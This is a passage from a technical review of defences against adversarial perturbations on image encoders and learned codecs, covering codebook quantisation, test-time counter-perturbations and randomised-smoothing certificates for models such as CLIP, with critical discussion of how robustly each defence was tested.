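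Hu and colleagues try to keep boundaries far away by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the codebook vectors towards right angles with one another. In their tests, larger codebooks were more robust, even though they usually have smaller cells, which should be easier to leave. Distance between the vectors therefore can't fully explain the system's robustness. Larger codebooks may be more robust because a code that crosses a boundary lands on a more similar vector, so each error matters less.

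The full system also drops half of the patches, especially those that attacks tend to change most. Another module gives less weight to features that attacks activate, and the whole system undergoes adversarial training. The results below are for small photographs from CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 0.016, or about 4 grey levels.

| System under attack | Model used to compute the attack | Accuracy |
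|---|---|---|
| Codebook system | Codebook system | 68.7% |
| Codebook system | Transformer-based system | 82.3% |
| Codebook system | ResNet-based system | 85.3% |
| Transformer-based system | Transformer-based system | 9.5% |
| ResNet-based system | ResNet-based system | 8.2% |

The first row comes from a white-box attack on the defended system, which is the right kind of test, but the attack took only five steps. Rounding also has no useful gradient. Training gets around this by treating the rounding step as if it left the code unchanged. An attacker can do the same, but the resulting gradient may point the search in poor directions. A longer search that aimed at codes near boundaries might well lower the 68.7%. The comparison with the other two systems also doesn't separate the codebook's effect from the effects of masking and adversarial training.

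The codebook reduces the number of symbols sent, which is unusual for a defence. For classification, the system sends 196 radio symbols per picture, compared with 53,760 for a JPEG link with error correction. However, the JPEG link delivers a viewable picture, while the 196 symbols only have to support a choice among ten classes. Dropping patches can reduce accuracy when the attack is weaker. At the full attack budget, keeping half of the patches gave the best accuracy, but at half that budget, accuracy rose as the system kept more.

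Rounding alone does not make an encoder robust. Learned image codecs also round their codes, but every codec that Chen and Ma attacked amplified the perturbation.

### Counter-perturbations

Some defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged and alter the picture before the final encoding. Test-time counterattack (TTC), a method from 2025, takes the received picture x′, which may or may not be perturbed, and looks for a small change c that will

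maximise ‖f(x′ + c) − f(x′)‖.

Here the defender runs the untargeted latent attack. The defender assumes that an attack has pushed the code into an unnatural region, so pushing it out again may restore the right answer. But the formula doesn't include the original meaning, so the push could go in the wrong direction and leave the answer wrong. It could also create an error on a clean picture.

The defender therefore has to judge whether the picture has been attacked. TTC adds slight random noise and measures how far the code moves, because attacked pictures tend to be unusually stable under such noise. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds this test unreliable and compares the effects of two noise levels, 4 and 32 grey levels. The codes of attacked pictures move much more when the noise increases. It also adapts the strength of the counter-perturbation to each picture. Against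 AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, here capped at only 1 grey level, the method raised CLIP's average accuracy from 0.07% to 56.86%. It lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

A weak test can make TTC look more robust than it is. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) reports that TTC kept accuracy at 78.8% on one set of photographs when the attacker took a single PGD step with a cap of 1 level, but only at 26.3% when the attacker took 100 steps with a cap of 4. According to Deng and colleagues, TTC also needs more steps against stronger attacks, so a defender would have to guess the attack's strength in advance.

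Kim and Um's defence creates several versions of the picture by shifting it, blurring it, recolouring it or adding noise. It computes a counter-perturbation for each version, applies it more strongly where the code seems unstable, and averages the resulting class scores. This kept accuracy at 80.6% under the strong attack and 90.9% on clean pictures.

Both papers define the attack as maximising CLIP's error without the counter-perturbation. An attacker who knows the defence would instead maximise the error of the whole procedure, averaging over many random versions of the picture. The figures for the first attack do not measure how well the defences would withstand the second.

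In their tests of random picture transformations, Malik and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the model's weights but not what the user does to the picture before encoding it. Under that condition, the transformations raised an ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of robust models. The transformations could be useful protection against perturbed pictures that circulate online, but the result is weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who has studied a particular service.

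Unlike a classifier, an image codec can check each version's reconstruction against the original, because the sender has the picture. Chen and Ma compress eight flipped and rotated versions, reverse the changes after decoding, and send the version with the smallest error. For the Ballé2018 codec, this cut the amplification of the perturbation from 13.8 to 8.6 dB, or from about 24 to 7 times in mean squared error. The method doesn't reduce compression efficiency on clean pictures, but it requires eight times as much encoding and decoding. Chen and Ma describe applying the flips and rotations to a finished attack, which is easier to defeat than an attack designed to spoil all eight versions. Cars that compare one another's feature maps make a similar check, but they use independent sensors instead of edits to one picture.

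Adversarial training lowered the figure for the same codec to 9.8 dB. With the usual perturbation budget, the codec compressed about as efficiently as before. Training with ten times the mean squared perturbation made it more robust but significantly worse at compressing clean images, especially at high quality.

### Certified codes

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change some property of the output. It covers every attacker who stays within that size, including one who knows the defence. The most common method for large networks is randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and outputs the most common label. *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

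r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the most common label occurs, p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. No perturbation with a total length ‖d‖ below 0.64 can change the label. The proof works because a short shift barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the share of each label by much.

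The same reasoning applies to the average of any quantity with fixed limits, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. Xia and colleagues use this to certify codes. Their smoothed encoder outputs the average code of many noisy copies. If s is the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' codes and the clean code, then for any perturbation of length at most ε, the similarity between the attacked smoothed code and the clean code is at least

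2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − ε/σ) − 1.

With s = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.57. It falls to 0.5 at ε = 0.30, a value of ε that Xia and colleagues would call the certified radius.

Ordinary encoders have small certified radii because noise changes their codes too much. To reduce this, Xia and colleagues add a small network that removes noise before encoding and another that corrects the code afterwards. At σ = 0.5, this raised CLIP's average radius from 0.101 to 0.455. If a perturbation is spread over a whole picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, the larger radius still covers a root-mean-square change of only about 0.3 grey levels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 12.2, about 27 times the certified radius. If only one value changes, the radius covers a change of up to about 116 levels.

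Computing the certificate required 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. Xia and colleagues used only eight in their tests with LLaVA, which is too few for a useful guarantee, so those results provide only experimental evidence. With perturbations capped at 16 levels, the defence cut the success of three targeted attacks from 88–94% to 3–6%, with no loss of accuracy on clean captions. The attackers had access to the encoder and the added networks, but Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations, which were not designed for this defence.

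Direct attacks on CLIP's smoothed code suggest that a better search could do more damage. At a perturbation length of 8, or about 5 grey levels on average, ordinary PGD left 79.8% of codes with a similarity above 0.5, while a version that adapts its step size left only 5.4%. Targeted attacks are harder, so the captioning results could still hold up, but they need to be tested with an attack designed for the smoothed encoder.

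### What a certified code says about meaning

A similarity of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. Suppose a picture's code has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.25 to a wrong one, and the captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. By Xia and colleagues' formula, the right caption is certain to stay ahead only if the attacked code keeps a similarity of more than

√(1 − (0.30 − 0.25)²/(2(1 − 0.8))) = 0.997

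to the clean code. A certificate of 0.5 is nowhere near enough. This helps explain why certification worked badly for captions. At σ = 0.25, CLIP with the added networks chose a correct caption for 56.1% of clean pictures, but Xia and colleagues could certify the choice for only 10.8% at a perturbation length of 0.25. For 50 well-separated ImageNet classes, they could certify 72.6% at twice that length, using more noise.

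A code can also lose its certificate and still be classified correctly. Under the stronger attack at a length of 16, only 0.6% of CLIP's codes stayed above 0.5, but a classifier using the codes was still right 86.2% of the time. The attack was designed to push codes away from their original values rather than toward a wrong class, so the 86.2% doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist an attack designed to fool it.

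Certificates of this kind also use the clean code as the reference, so if the encoder misreads a clean stop sign, the certificate applies to the misreading. They do not cover a radio signal that an attacker adds after encoding, or a rotation or wrinkle that changes the picture by more than the certified length.

Smoothing the code itself can certify robustness to changes made after encoding. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tests this on bird photographs with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as wing colour, and then use them to choose the species. It also tests a certificate that gives the number of named features that could flip without changing the predicted species, which is much easier to interpret than a distance between codes. By this measure, the concept models were not consistently more robust than a standard network, and with noise on the code,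 the standard network generally had larger certified radii. Flipping more features at random during smoothing could increase the certified number of flips while making the species predictions less accurate.
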